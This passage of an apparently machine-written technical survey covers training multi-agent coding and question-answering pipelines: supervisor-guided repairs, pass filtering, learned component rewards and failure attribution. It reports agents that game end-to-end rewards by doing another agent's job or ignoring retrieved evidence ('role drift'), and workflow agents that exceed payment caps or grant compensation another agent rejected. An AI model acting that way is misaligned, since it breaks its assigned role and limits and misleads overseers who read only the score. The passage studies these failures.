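The exception is a wrong diagnosis that still leads to passing tests. Suppose the supervisor had blamed the coding agent in the team problem and told it the correct formula. The coding agent could then have written a correct program while the plan still contained the instruction to divide by 3. The program would pass the tests, and the faulty plan would go into the training set with it. Training on this example would teach the coding agent to ignore its plan and give the planning agent a bad plan to learn from.

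### Keeping only what passes

Lee, Cho and Choi select trajectories by pass-based filtering, which keeps a trajectory only if the final program passes its tests. A simpler filter that checked only for a valid format, with every tag in place, would have kept the plan for teams of three if it was perfectly formatted. Such a filter would still teach an agent to produce text that the next stage can read, which small models badly need to learn.

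The pass filter also discards a good plan if the coding agent writes a faulty program. For training data, losing good examples is usually better than keeping bad ones, since researchers can collect more examples but can't easily find the bad ones among thousands.

The filter catches only the faults that the tests expose. The paper's text refers to unit tests, while the supervisor's prompt mentions a failure on the sample tests. If the loop sometimes checked only the samples, a program like the one for rising temperatures could have passed and entered the training set despite its fault.

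Lee, Cho and Choi also used the filter for the other two agents, without a supervisor. For the retrieval agent, a strong model (DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-32B) solved each problem and wrote out every intermediate step. If its program passed, its retrieval output became an example. For the debugging agent, the small model wrote the plan and the code, and a strong model debugged the program when it failed, so the debugging agent learned from the kinds of bugs it would have to fix.

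A pass also doesn't prove that each step was right. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains teams of agents to analyse disasters from geographic data, warns that a successful run can contain local faults that later agents compensated for. An agent trained on such runs learns to tolerate faults, and this may stop working when conditions change. For example, the off-by-one planner and coder produce passing runs, so a pass filter keeps both the misnumbered plans and the programs that undo the misnumbering, and further training strengthens both habits. *GeoDisaster* instead replaces each faulty action with one that meets the requirements for that agent's own step. This catches hidden faults, but somebody has to write down what each step requires, which is hard for a plan in plain English.

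The filter also changes which problems are in the training set, because hard cases fail more often. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small on-device models, a student model began each task and a stronger teacher finished it. When the researchers kept only the teacher's continuations that passed verification, 4,082 of 12,180 episodes remained, and the student's accuracy on multi-turn tasks fell to 16.5%. They attribute this mainly to the loss of difficult recoveries, since only 37.2% of the continuations passed. The filter also removed almost three quarters of the student's training text, so a shortage of data may explain part of the drop. The same could happen in MapCoder-Lite, where the small model never learns from the failures that the supervisor couldn't repair.

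### Results for the whole system

With all four agents trained, MapCoder-Lite solved 30 of the 106 xCodeEval problems (28.3%), compared with 14 (13.2%) for the same pipeline before training. One table in the paper prints 29, but the percentage and a more detailed breakdown both give 30. The next table converts the percentages that Lee, Cho and Choi report into numbers of problems. The two larger models ran the original MapCoder prompts without extra training.

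| Pipeline | xCodeEval (106) | APPS (150) | CodeContests (165) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 14 | 9 | 10 | 15.3 GB |
| MapCoder-Lite (7B) | 30 | 12 | 22 | 15.6 GB |
| 14B, untrained | 30 | 15 | 26 | 29.6 GB |
| 32B, untrained | 35 | 20 | 30 | 65.6 GB |

The gain on xCodeEval is almost certainly real. Both versions of the pipeline attempted the same problems, so a paired test uses only the problems that one version solved and the other didn't. If training made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either version. The paper gives only totals, but even in the least favourable case, where the trained pipeline solved none of the 14 problems the untrained one solved, the p-value is 0.023. On CodeContests, it is 0.050 in the least favourable case and lower if the two versions solved any problem in common. The gain on APPS is only three problems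 and could easily be due to chance.

MapCoder-Lite roughly matches a model twice its size on xCodeEval and trails it slightly on the other two benchmarks. It uses about a quarter of the 32B model's memory and generates each token (a word or part of a word) 3.7 times as fast. The speed matters because MapCoder with the 32B model took 27.5 hours and 3,095 model calls to attempt the 165 CodeContests problems on one A100 GPU.

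Making the training data took longer than one such run, but the researchers had to do it only once. On two A100s, the retrieval data took two to three days, the debugging data four to five days, and the planning and coding data 16 hours. Calls to DeepSeek-V3, which served as both supervisor and debugger, cost $20 to $30 in total. The supervisor costs little because it writes only a short comment on each failed run.

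Much of the improvement may have come from better formatting. The untrained pipeline had 29 format failures on xCodeEval, 30 on APPS and 59 on CodeContests, while the trained one had none. Lee, Cho and Choi also tested MapCoder-Lite on MBPP, a set of 397 short programming exercises. It solved 336, compared with 268 for the untrained pipeline. That is a gain of 68, and format failures also fell by 68, to none. These may not be the same 68 exercises, but a more forgiving parser might have closed much of the gap without training. On HumanEval, another set of short exercises, the score rose by 20 problems out of 164 while format failures fell by only 13, so at least seven of the new solutions came from something other than better formatting.

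The method also helped other models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained pipeline solved no xCodeEval problems, direct prompting solved 7, and the trained pipeline solved 17. CodeLlama-7B, an older model for programming, improved only from 1 to 3.

### When one agent's training changes another's score

Lee, Cho and Choi also trained the agents in different combinations and tested the pipeline on the 106 xCodeEval problems. They counted the problems solved before the debugging agent intervened separately from those solved after.

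| Trained agents | Solved without debugging | Rescued by debugging | Total | Format failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3 | 14 | 29 |
| Retrieval | 17 | 3 | 20 | 12 |
| Retrieval, planning | 18 | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Retrieval, planning, coding | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| Retrieval, planning, debugging | 17 | 12 | 29 | 0 |
| All four | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 |

With trained retrieval and planning agents already in place, training the coding agent raised the number of problems solved without debugging from 18 to 24. But the total solved fell from 28 to 26, because the debugging agent fixed 2 problems instead of 10.

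Lee, Cho and Choi explain that better first programs often bypass the debugging agent. This accounts for most but not all of the drop in rescues. Suppose the trained coding agent solved the original 18 problems plus six of the ten that debugging used to rescue. If the debugging agent still rescued the other four, the total would stay at 28, but it rescued only two problems. Perhaps the trained coding agent's remaining mistakes were harder to fix, or the untrained debugging agent coped less well with an unfamiliar style of code. Either would be an interaction of the kind Wu and colleagues describe.

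Two problems are far too few to establish this, though. Even if the trained version lost two problems and gained none, the p-value would be 0.5. It is more certain that a clear local gain produced little or no gain in the final total. The trained coding agent solved six or seven more problems at the first attempt, but the total changed by −2 with the untrained debugging agent and by +1 with the trained one. An engineer who measured only the coding agent would have expected a much larger improvement in the total.

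Training the planning agent had almost the reverse effect. Problems solved without debugging rose only from 17 to 18, but problems rescued by debugging rose from 3 to 10, although nobody had trained the debugging agent. The debugging agent also works from the plan, so a better plan can help even if the first program fails. The last 12 format failures also disappeared, which gave the later agents more problems to work on.

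An experiment with the original MapCoder supports the same conclusion. Islam and colleagues removed agents one or two at a time and ran the rest on HumanEval with ChatGPT. The planning agent added 10 points when the debugging agent was present (from 70% to 80%) but only 4 when it was absent (from 62% to 66%). The retrieval agent added only 4 points with debugging but 14 without it, so the debugging agent may have made up for missing examples but not for a missing plan. Every score is an even whole number, which suggests a sample of about 50 problems, so each of these contrasts may reflect a difference of only three to five problems.

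Lee, Cho and Choi tried a different way to strengthen the coding role, replacing the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model of the same size trained specially for programming. The score fell, as it did when they made the same swap for other single agents. They suggest that the specialised model is less adaptable and worse at using context. It also followed the required formats less reliably, which alone may explain the drop.

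Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model built for reasoning, solved 24 of the 106 problems (22.6%) when prompted directly but only 4 (3.8%) in the untrained pipeline without a debugging agent. This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, regardless of which problems each setup solved). After agent-by-agent training, the same three-agent pipeline solved 32.

A model can be good at a task and still be nearly useless in a pipeline built to do it. The cause may be output that the next stage couldn't read, rather than bad reasoning by the agents about one another's work. The distinction matters when deciding what to fix, because a better parser costs much less than a supervisor and a training run.

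### How much does the supervisor add?

These totals don't measure the supervisor's contribution alone, because the full system combines the supervisor's examples with a trained debugging agent and data from strong models. Lee, Cho and Choi compared the data sources in a separate experiment on the same 106 xCodeEval problems, without a debugging stage.

| Retrieval data | Planning and coding data | Solved |
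|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 |
| Strong model, unfiltered | None | 17 |
| Strong model, passing runs only | None | 18 |
| Strong model, passing runs only | Strong model, passing runs only | 20 |
| Strong model, passing runs only | Supervised repairs | 24 |

The pass filter raised the number of problems solved from 17 to 18 for the retrieval agent. Strong models seldom break the format, so a format filter would probably have kept nearly all of the unfiltered data. There is therefore almost no evidence that filtering by passes is better than filtering by format for retrieval. The pass filter should matter more for plans and programs, which affect the tests more directly, but the experiment doesn't include unfiltered versions of those.

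The case for the supervisor rests on the last two rows, where supervised repairs led to 24 solved problems and strong-model data to 20. In the best case, the supervised version solved four new problems and lost none. The chance that four coin tosses all land the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

so the difference can't reach the usual 5% threshold, whichever problems the two versions solved. If the supervised version gained nine problems and lost five, which is just as compatible with the totals, the p-value is 0.42. Even with no losses, the supervised version would have needed to gain six problems to reach significance.

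Other results in the paper show that the score can easily change by four problems. Lee, Cho and Choi tried nine combinations of adapter sizes for the three agents, and the number of solved problems ranged from 18 to 24. Reducing only the retrieval adapter from rank 32 to rank 8 lowered the score by four problems, as many as the supervisor is credited with adding. Full fine-tuning solved 20 problems, the same number as adapters trained on the strong-model data.

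The 24 is also the best of those nine results. Lee, Cho and Choi chose rank 32 because it scored highest on these 106 problems and reported that same score, so some of it is probably luck that wouldn't carry over to new problems. They report only one result for the strong-model data, so it didn't have the same chance to benefit from a lucky setting.

Even if the gain is real, it might not come from finding the faulty agent, because the two sets of training data also differ in which model wrote them. The small model wrote the plans and programs in the supervised set, while a strong model wrote those in the other. Small models often learn less from a much stronger model's text, since they may copy its surface patterns without the reasoning behind them. Lee, Cho and Choi call this the capacity gap and give it as one of their reasons for having the small model write its own examples. The supervised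 data might therefore have worked better because they were in the small model's own style.

The researchers' further claim that the capacity gap is no longer a concern, because the small model produced every example, seems too strong. In the team problem, the small model wrote the corrected plan only after DeepSeek-V3 had given it the formula. The researchers then removed the feedback and trained the small model to find the formula unaided. Since the idea came from the large model, the small model may still be unable to find it on similar problems.

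The two sets also differ in whose code had to pass. A strong model's plan entered the training set if that model's own program worked, while a supervised plan entered only if the small coding agent could turn it into a working program. This is probably the best argument for the method, because it selects for plans that this coding agent can follow. In the earlier formula, it should raise $a$, the chance of success after a right plan, as well as $q$, the chance of a right plan. But this benefit comes from testing plans on the small coding agent, which researchers could do without a supervisor.

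Lee, Cho and Choi didn't compare training on the supervised data with training on data made without the diagnosis. For example, the small model could retry each failed problem up to ten times, and the solutions that passed could be used for training. These data would come from the same model, coding agent and filter as the supervised data, so only the diagnosis would be missing. The researchers also didn't compare targeted regeneration with giving the feedback to all three agents and regenerating everything, which would show whether singling out one agent helps.

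Resampling would probably do well on problems that the small model can sometimes solve. If the model has a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts will pass 65% of the time. With a 2% chance, this falls to 18%. The supervisor should therefore be most useful on problems that the small model almost never solves by itself, and a fair comparison would report those problems separately.

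## How can changes to single agents be made to serve the whole system?

SiriuS, like MapCoder-Lite, trains agents only on runs that succeeded, but it never tries to name the faulty agent.

*SiriuS* (Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) runs a pipeline of agents on training questions with known answers. If the final answer is right, it adds each agent's input and output to that agent's training set, without checking which steps mattered. If the final answer is wrong, it tries to repair the agents one at a time. A critic model reads the question, the agent's output and the correct answer, and writes feedback. The agent writes a new output and rephrases it to read like a first attempt, and the agents downstream rerun on it. If the final answer is now right, the new outputs become training examples for the repaired agent and every agent after it. *SiriuS* then fine-tunes each agent on its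 own set, and can repeat the cycle with the trained agents.

Trying every agent in turn takes more runs than a diagnosis would, but it removes the risk of picking the wrong agent to fix. The bigger weakness is that the critic sees the correct answer. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the only answers are yes, no and maybe, so an agent that learns its "yes" was wrong can often reach the right answer with poor reasoning, and the filter would keep that run.

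Zhao and colleagues report that SiriuS achieved relative gains of 2.86% to 21.88% over the best alternative, using GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The percentages imply quite small test sets in physics and chemistry, two of the three subjects. The 2.86% gain is 36 correct physics answers out of 107 instead of 35, and the 21.88% gain is 39 correct chemistry answers out of 65 instead of 32. On PubMedQA's 500 test questions, SiriuS answered 12 more correctly than an untrained multi-agent baseline with GPT-3.5-turbo and 14 more with GPT-4o-mini. Without the repaired runs, the gain was 8 questions with either model, so most of the benefit came from keeping successful runs, and repair added only 4 to 6 questions.

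A second experiment on PubMedQA gives better evidence about how trained agents depend on one another. An actor answers the question, a judge decides whether the answer is right, and a critic advises the actor on answers the judge rejects. After training all three, the researchers replaced one agent at a time with its untrained version.

| Trained agents | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
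| None | 47.6% | 58.2% |
| Actor, judge, critic | 50.6% | 66.8% |
| Judge, critic | 49.0% | 54.4% |
| Actor, critic | 40.2% | 59.4% |
| Actor, judge | 50.4% | 64.2% |

With GPT-3.5-turbo, a trained actor and critic with an untrained judge scored lower than three untrained agents. The gap is 37 questions out of 500, which is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02 if the two scores are treated as independent samples). The untrained judge often rejects correct answers, and the trained actor and critic may be more likely to change an answer after the judge rejects it. With GPT-4o-mini, leaving only the actor untrained also put the system below the score of three untrained agents, but that gap could easily be chance. An engineer who trains agents together and later replaces one should therefore test the whole system again.

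### A learned score for each component

SiriuS gives every agent in a successful run the same credit. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much a particular output helps. It gives each component of a pipeline a local reward function, which takes the component's input and output and returns a number. A component may be an agent, a trainable model or a setting such as the number of documents a search returns. One language model with eight billion weights computes all the rewards, with a small separate output layer for each component.

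The rewards are useful only if they predict the final result. Write $x_k$ for the input of component $k$, $y$ and $y'$ for two outputs it might produce, $r_k$ for its local reward and $R$ for the score of the whole system. The local-global alignment condition is

$$r_k(x_k, y) \ge r_k(x_k, y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y']$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the random behaviour of the downstream components. In words, if one output has a higher local reward than another, the rest of the system must on average do at least as well with the first output as with the second.

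To train a reward function, Optimas runs the pipeline as far as component $k$, samples two different outputs from it, runs the downstream components on each, and compares the final scores. In the example of the planner and coder that disagree about numbering, plan A wrongly counts from 1 and plan B correctly counts from 0, but the coder subtracts 1 from every position in either plan. If ten runs of the coder on plan A produce nine passing programs and ten runs on plan B produce four, the estimated scores are 0.9 and 0.4, so Optimas trains the reward function to prefer plan A.

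Suppose also that the reward function currently gives plan A 0.5 and plan B 1.0, because B looks more correct. Training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The difference is −0.5, so $\sigma$ is about 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the rewards to 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, $\sigma$ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The reward function then scores the misnumbered plan higher because that is the plan this coder can use.

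Ten runs per plan would be expensive. For the product-recommendation system, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues allow two full runs per comparison, one for each output. In the example, with a single run of each plan, plan A would win 54% of comparisons and plan B would win 4%. The comparisons that produce a winner would nearly always pick the right plan, but the other 42% would be ties.

Any change to the system can make the reward functions outdated. If engineers retrain the coder to use positions as written, plan B becomes the better plan, but the planner's reward function still scores plan A higher. A change to the planner also gives the coder inputs that the coder's reward function was not trained on. After each accepted change, Optimas collects a small batch of new comparisons and trains the reward functions a little further. It mixes in older comparisons to keep the training stable, though in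 this case they would still rank plan A higher.

### Twenty tasks decide whether a change stays

In each round, Optimas picks a component at random and tries to raise its local reward. For a prompt, it generates a few candidates and takes the one with the highest average reward. For a trainable model, it uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It then runs the whole system on 20 validation tasks held back from training and keeps the change only if the total score goes up.

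This rule rejects most changes that do serious harm, but 20 tasks are too few to show much more than that. A worthless change that flips the results of four tasks at random has a 5 in 16 chance (31%) of gaining more tasks than it loses, and Optimas would then keep it.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. Of the methods in the table, HBC trains each component to imitate outputs that led to good results. TextGrad has a language model criticise each component's output and revises the prompts to match, while DSPy searches for better instructions. Scores are out of 100, and an arrow marks a score below the unoptimised system's.

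| Method | Amazon (shopping) | PubMedQA (medicine) | STaRK-Prime (biomedical search) | HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | BigCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 21.2 | 57.5 | 40.7 | 33.8 | 36.7 |
| HBC | 21.6 | 58.8 | 37.0 ↓ | 21.2 ↓ | 27.8 ↓ |
| TextGrad | 20.9 ↓ | 57.0 ↓ | 41.3 | 24.9 ↓ | 35.7 ↓ |
| DSPy | 18.2 ↓ | 60.3 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 33.8 ↓ |
| Optimas | 24.2 | 69.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 38.9 |

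Of the methods tested on all five systems, only Optimas improved every one. Several of the other methods' drops are small enough to be noise, including three of TextGrad's four, but the drops of 9 to 13 points on HotpotQA are not. TextGrad and DSPy also chose their final prompts using the same 20 validation tasks. A validation check alone therefore didn't prevent the drops, so the learned rewards probably matter too.

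The reported average gain of 11.92% is relative to the best baseline, but on two systems the comparison leaves out the highest-scoring alternative. On Amazon that was REINFORCE, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which scored 21.9, and on BigCodeBench it was the unoptimised system. Measured against the highest-scoring alternative on every system, the average gain is about 10.6%.

The size of the improvement also varies a lot. On Amazon, Optimas solved about 24 of 99 test tasks, compared with 21 for the unoptimised system, and on BigCodeBench the difference was fewer than two tasks out of 70. On PubMedQA, a method that only chooses which language model each agent runs on reached 67.9, so most of the improvement there came from better models. The gains on STaRK-Prime and HotpotQA are more convincing, though part of the HotpotQA gain may come from shorter answers, because the score there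 penalises extra words. The local reward learned to score short outputs higher, and the optimised prompt limited their length.

The most useful result for anyone building a supervisor may be a side experiment on ranking. The researchers tested how well learned rewards and GPT-4o could predict which of two outputs from one component would lead to the better final result. The learned rewards were correct 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, was correct 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. At least in these systems, a capable model's judgment of a single output therefore did not help predict what the rest of the pipeline would do with it.

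### Improvements that need two changes at once

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas converges to a point where no change to a single component would raise the score. The proof treats the rewards as perfectly aligned, which a 78% ranking accuracy is not. Even a perfect version could stop well short of the best system. Here are some invented success rates for the planner and the coder:

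| | Coder subtracts 1 | Coder uses positions as written |
|---|---|---|
| Planner counts from 1 | 90% | 40% |
| Planner counts from 0 | 40% | 95% |

Raising a pipeline's success rate from 90% to 95% can require correcting its planner and coder together. If correcting either one alone lowers the rate to 40%, a rule that tests one change at a time rejects both corrections and leaves the pipeline at 90%.

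*ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for optimising prompts, can make such a move because it tests combinations. It first has a language model study successful runs and describe how each step affects the final answer. For each failed run, the model compares the final answer with the correct one, explains the error, and uses its descriptions to work out what each step should have produced instead.

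In one example from the ADOPT paper, the question was where the game Angry Birds first launched. The pipeline answered "iOS and Maemo devices", but the reference answer is New Zealand. The search step's query was "Where did the Angry Birds game first launch", which can be interpreted as a question about platforms. ADOPT corrected the query to specify the country where the game was first released. The method collects such corrections from many failures and uses them to write several candidate prompts for each step. It then searches for the combination of prompts with the best end-to-end score.

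With Qwen2.5-72B, ADOPT scored 0.69 for accuracy on HotpotQA and 0.71 on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for the best competing method. Its scores fell to 0.62 and 0.66 without the search over combinations, and slightly less, to 0.64 and 0.67, without the analysis of how steps depend on one another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues explain that keeping a step's old prompt is sometimes better than using its newly optimised one.

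### Right answers from agents that stop doing their jobs

Judging every agent by the final result creates the opposite danger, because an agent can raise the score by doing another agent's job or ignoring its own. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this role drift and list Optimas among the methods that do nothing to prevent it. They trained two pipelines with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers.

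In one pipeline, a decomposer with seven billion parameters uses supporting passages to split a question into simpler ones, which a solver with half a billion parameters answers in order. One question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer should have first asked where Imperial is, then referred to the solver's answer as "#1". Instead, it found the answer in the passages and wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into the later sub-questions, which left the solver less to work out.

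Before training, 14% of sub-questions contained a planted answer. By the end, 60% did, with a sudden jump after the fourth of ten passes through the training data. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.55, so the final score alone would have looked like a great success. When the researchers added a penalty for leaving the assigned role, planted answers stayed at about 14%, but accuracy reached only 0.297. The penalty removed an average of 86% of the gain across three training runs (82% if calculated from the averaged accuracies).

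Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning was the decomposer doing the solver's job. That is probably right, though the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. With the penalty, successive changes to the decomposer's weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, which could mean either that there was little else to learn or that the penalty made learning difficult. The researchers chose a very weak solver to increase the pressure to drift, so 86% shouldn't be taken as typical.

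The other pipeline searches Wikipedia for a passage, and a reader agent uses it to answer a yes-or-no question. To test whether the reader still used the passage, the researchers replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, a question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, and the altered passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada. At first, the reader followed the altered evidence 86% of the time. After training this fell to 54%, close to the 51% expected of a reader that ignores the passage. (A table of results from late in training gives 59%.)

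When a reader agent learns to answer from memory instead of from the passages it retrieves, it is co-adapting to the search step. That step sometimes returns a bad passage, so answering from memory is often safer, and training rewards it. The reader will then give outdated answers when the facts change, and improving the search step may no longer help much.

### Holding agents to their roles

The penalty, which Cao and colleagues call Role Anchor, compares an agent's behaviour under two prompts. One describes its role, and the other is a neutral prompt without the role instructions. For each possible next token $v$, the effect of the role prompt is

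$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{role prompt}) - \log p(v \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The method subtracts the average of $u$ over the five most likely tokens, because raising $u$ equally for all five doesn't change the agent's preferences. It does the same for a frozen copy of the agent from before the reinforcement learning. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two sets of values, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ and subtracted from the reward.

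In a simplified example with only two tokens, the role prompt originally raised the log-probability of "#1" by 1.5 and lowered that of "Pecos" by 1.5. If training removes this effect, both values become 0, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $(1.5^2 + 1.5^2)/2 = 2.25$. If the effect stays the same, the penalty is zero, however much the agent's other behaviour has changed.

That freedom lets the agent keep learning, but it also means the agent isn't penalized if it plants more answers under both prompts by the same proportion. This doesn't seem to have happened in the experiments, where planted answers stayed near their original level. The method also relies on a role prompt that already works. Before training, the decomposer planted answers in 13% of sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one, which is a fairly modest effect to preserve.

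How much accuracy an agent loses under the penalty depends on how much it can improve within its role. For the reader agent, the penalty kept evidence-following at 0.87 but lowered accuracy from 0.447 to 0.380. The decomposer's accuracy fell far more. In a separate test of different penalty strengths, the reader agent's accuracy was 0.41 with a weak penalty and 0.34 without one, which suggests that a weak penalty might improve accuracy. This evidence is weak, however, because the reader agent's accuracy without a penalty was 0.447 in the main results. Role Anchor needs access to token probabilities and trainable weights, so it can't be used with models that engineers can reach only through a company's interface.

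Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on why the engineers divided the work. If they only want correct answers to questions like those in training, a decomposer that solves the problem itself may be fine, although a single model would then be simpler. If they need answers that follow the documents, or steps that someone can check, the higher score is misleading.

### A reviewer and a retest

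Some requirements can be written down and checked directly. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulates company workflows in which agents can finish the task while breaking an organisation-wide rule. In one workflow, five service agents may each approve payments of up to $20 to a customer, but total compensation must stay within $40 a quarter. In one run, the agents paid $15, $20, $5, $10 and $15, which were all within the individual limit but totalled $65. Such violations occurred in 47 of 60 runs across ten models.

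EAIR uses separate agents to write and check changes to a workflow. An auditor agent reads the record of a run, finds where the workflow broke the rule and states what must change. A repair agent then edits the workflow's code, but it may not change the models, the task or the scoring. A reviewer agent compares the old and new versions and can send the change back with reasons. Finally, the changed workflow runs on new cases, where it must avoid the original failure and keep at least 95% of its usefulness for the task.

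For the payments, the change was a check that totals what the customer has received that quarter before any agent can pay. The reviewer approved it in the second round, and no total exceeded $40 in 20 new runs. Across five workflows, the targeted failure occurred in 3 of 100 new runs, compared with 44 of the 100 runs the auditor had examined earlier.

That comparison may overstate how much the changes helped. The researchers had selected the earlier runs to include many failures, and those runs came from several models, while all the new ones used GPT-5.6 Sol. The payment check still looks effective, since GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the cap in two of six runs without it. The evidence is weaker for the change to a workflow in which agents tend to accept a senior manager's false claim that an outside vendor caused an outage. The changed workflow had no failures in 20 runs, but the closely related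 GPT-5.6 Terra had none in 12 runs of the original. All three remaining failures came from the 20 new runs of a workflow in which a tentative discount can reach the customer as an approved one. GPT-5.6 Terra had failed there at about the same rate before any change (two in 15 runs).

A retest is also limited by the cases it includes. In a test of one contract-review workflow, all 20 contracts were defective. The changed version correctly escalated all of them to a human instead of signing them, but a workflow that escalated every contract it received would have scored just as well.

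The auditor also looked for other problems in the new runs and reported 30. It had reported such problems in 33 of 56 earlier runs that lacked the targeted failure, so the changes didn't necessarily cause them. Several came from the payment workflow, where the finance agent rejected a request for compensation and another agent then granted it under its own authority. The new check on totals doesn't catch this, because the total is still below $40.

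## How often does a supervisor blame the right agent?

A supervisor like the one in MapCoder-Lite can direct a repair well only if it can tell which agent went wrong. Researchers test this ability, called failure attribution, by giving a model the record of a failed run and comparing its answer with the judgment of people who studied the same record. In the best results from 2026, models name the right agent about two thirds to four fifths of the time. They find the exact step in about half of short runs but only about a third of long ones. These figures depend heavily on how fault is defined, which is difficult to settle.

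### Two definitions of the culprit

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work uses. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the trajectory that results from correcting the mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$. The pair $(i,t)$ is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

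A run can contain several decisive errors, and the culprit is the earliest.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return. If $C(\tau_{\le t})$ is the set of ways in which the run could continue after step $t$, the culprit is the agent that acts at

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every continuation in } C(\tau_{\le t}) \text{ fails}\,\}.$$

The two definitions disagree on this invented run. A user asks by what percentage a bakery's revenue grew. A table shows that it rose from \$400,000 to \$500,000, so the answer is 25%. At step 1, a research agent misreads the second figure as \$450,000. At step 2, a calculating agent uses that figure and gets 12.5%. At step 3, a checking agent, whose job is to compare the figures with the table, approves them. At step 4, a writing agent reports 12.5%.

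The research agent is at fault under the definition of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, because correcting step 1 would have rescued the run. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is at fault, because the run could still recover until the check failed. Taken literally, their condition that "every continuation fails" would often point to the last step, since the writing agent might still notice the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking which agent was responsible for catching it.

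In a variant of this example, there is no checking agent, and the calculating agent makes a second, independent error. It sees only the two figures and divides the increase by the new revenue instead of the old, so the run's answer is 50/450, or 11.1%. Correcting only the research agent gives 100/500, or 20%, and correcting only the calculating agent gives 50/400, or 12.5%. Neither answer is right, so if each agent would repeat its own mistake after the other was corrected, the run has no decisive error.

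Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that correcting an action also makes all later actions correct. The research agent then becomes the culprit. But under this assumption, correcting the first mistake always rescues the run, however minor that mistake was, which makes the definition much less informative. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the action whose correction reduces the failure most. In the example, that is again the research agent's action, because correcting it leaves the answer 5 points off, compared with 12.5 for the calculating agent's.

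### The first scores

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs on questions that mostly require web research. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for each question. These logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator instructs agents that browse the web or read files. Some of these logs have 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours annotating the runs, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and discussed those until they agreed.

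GPT-4o then tried to find the agent and step at fault in three ways. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, averaged over both kinds of run, with and without the correct answer to the question. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, it found the exact step 14.2% of the time. The third method, repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, mostly scored in between. On the CaptainAgent runs, reading the whole log at once found the right step about 13% of the time, below the 19% expected from random guessing.

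A score below chance suggests a problem other than poor judgment, and part of that problem was miscounting steps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *DoVer* and found that GPT-4o gave a step number past the end of the log in 14% of the Magentic-One runs and 21% of the CaptainAgent runs. Printing a number beside each step raised its step accuracy from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One runs and from 15% to 40% on the CaptainAgent runs. The low scores from 2025 therefore understate how well even GPT-4o could identify the faulty step.

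Long logs were a harder problem to fix. In the original experiments, accuracy at identifying the exact step fell to nearly zero for logs of more than about 90 steps. The judgments were more useful when combined. All three methods blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing agent most often, as did the experts, so an engineer could learn which agent fails most even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

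### Training a model to find the culprit

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for failure attribution. People label failures too slowly to produce a large training set, so the researchers automated the labelling. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1 reads the log and the correct answer and proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything after that step. If the run fails again, DeepSeek-R1 corrects the second step of the original run instead, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. For successful runs, DeepSeek-R1 corrupts a random step, which becomes the label if the run then fails. This produced more than 2,000 examples.

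The labels from failed runs have a weakness, because a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose this happens 10% of the time and the real mistake is at the sixth step. Each rerun from an earlier step gives the agent at the sixth step a fresh chance to get it right. The probability that at least one of the five earlier reruns succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

so about 41% of such labels would point to a step that was too early.

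The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward is for naming the right agent. The other half is for naming the right step, with partial credit for coming close. This half is scored as $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between the model's answer and the right one. An exact answer scores 1, an answer one step away scores 0.61, and an answer two steps away scores 0.14.

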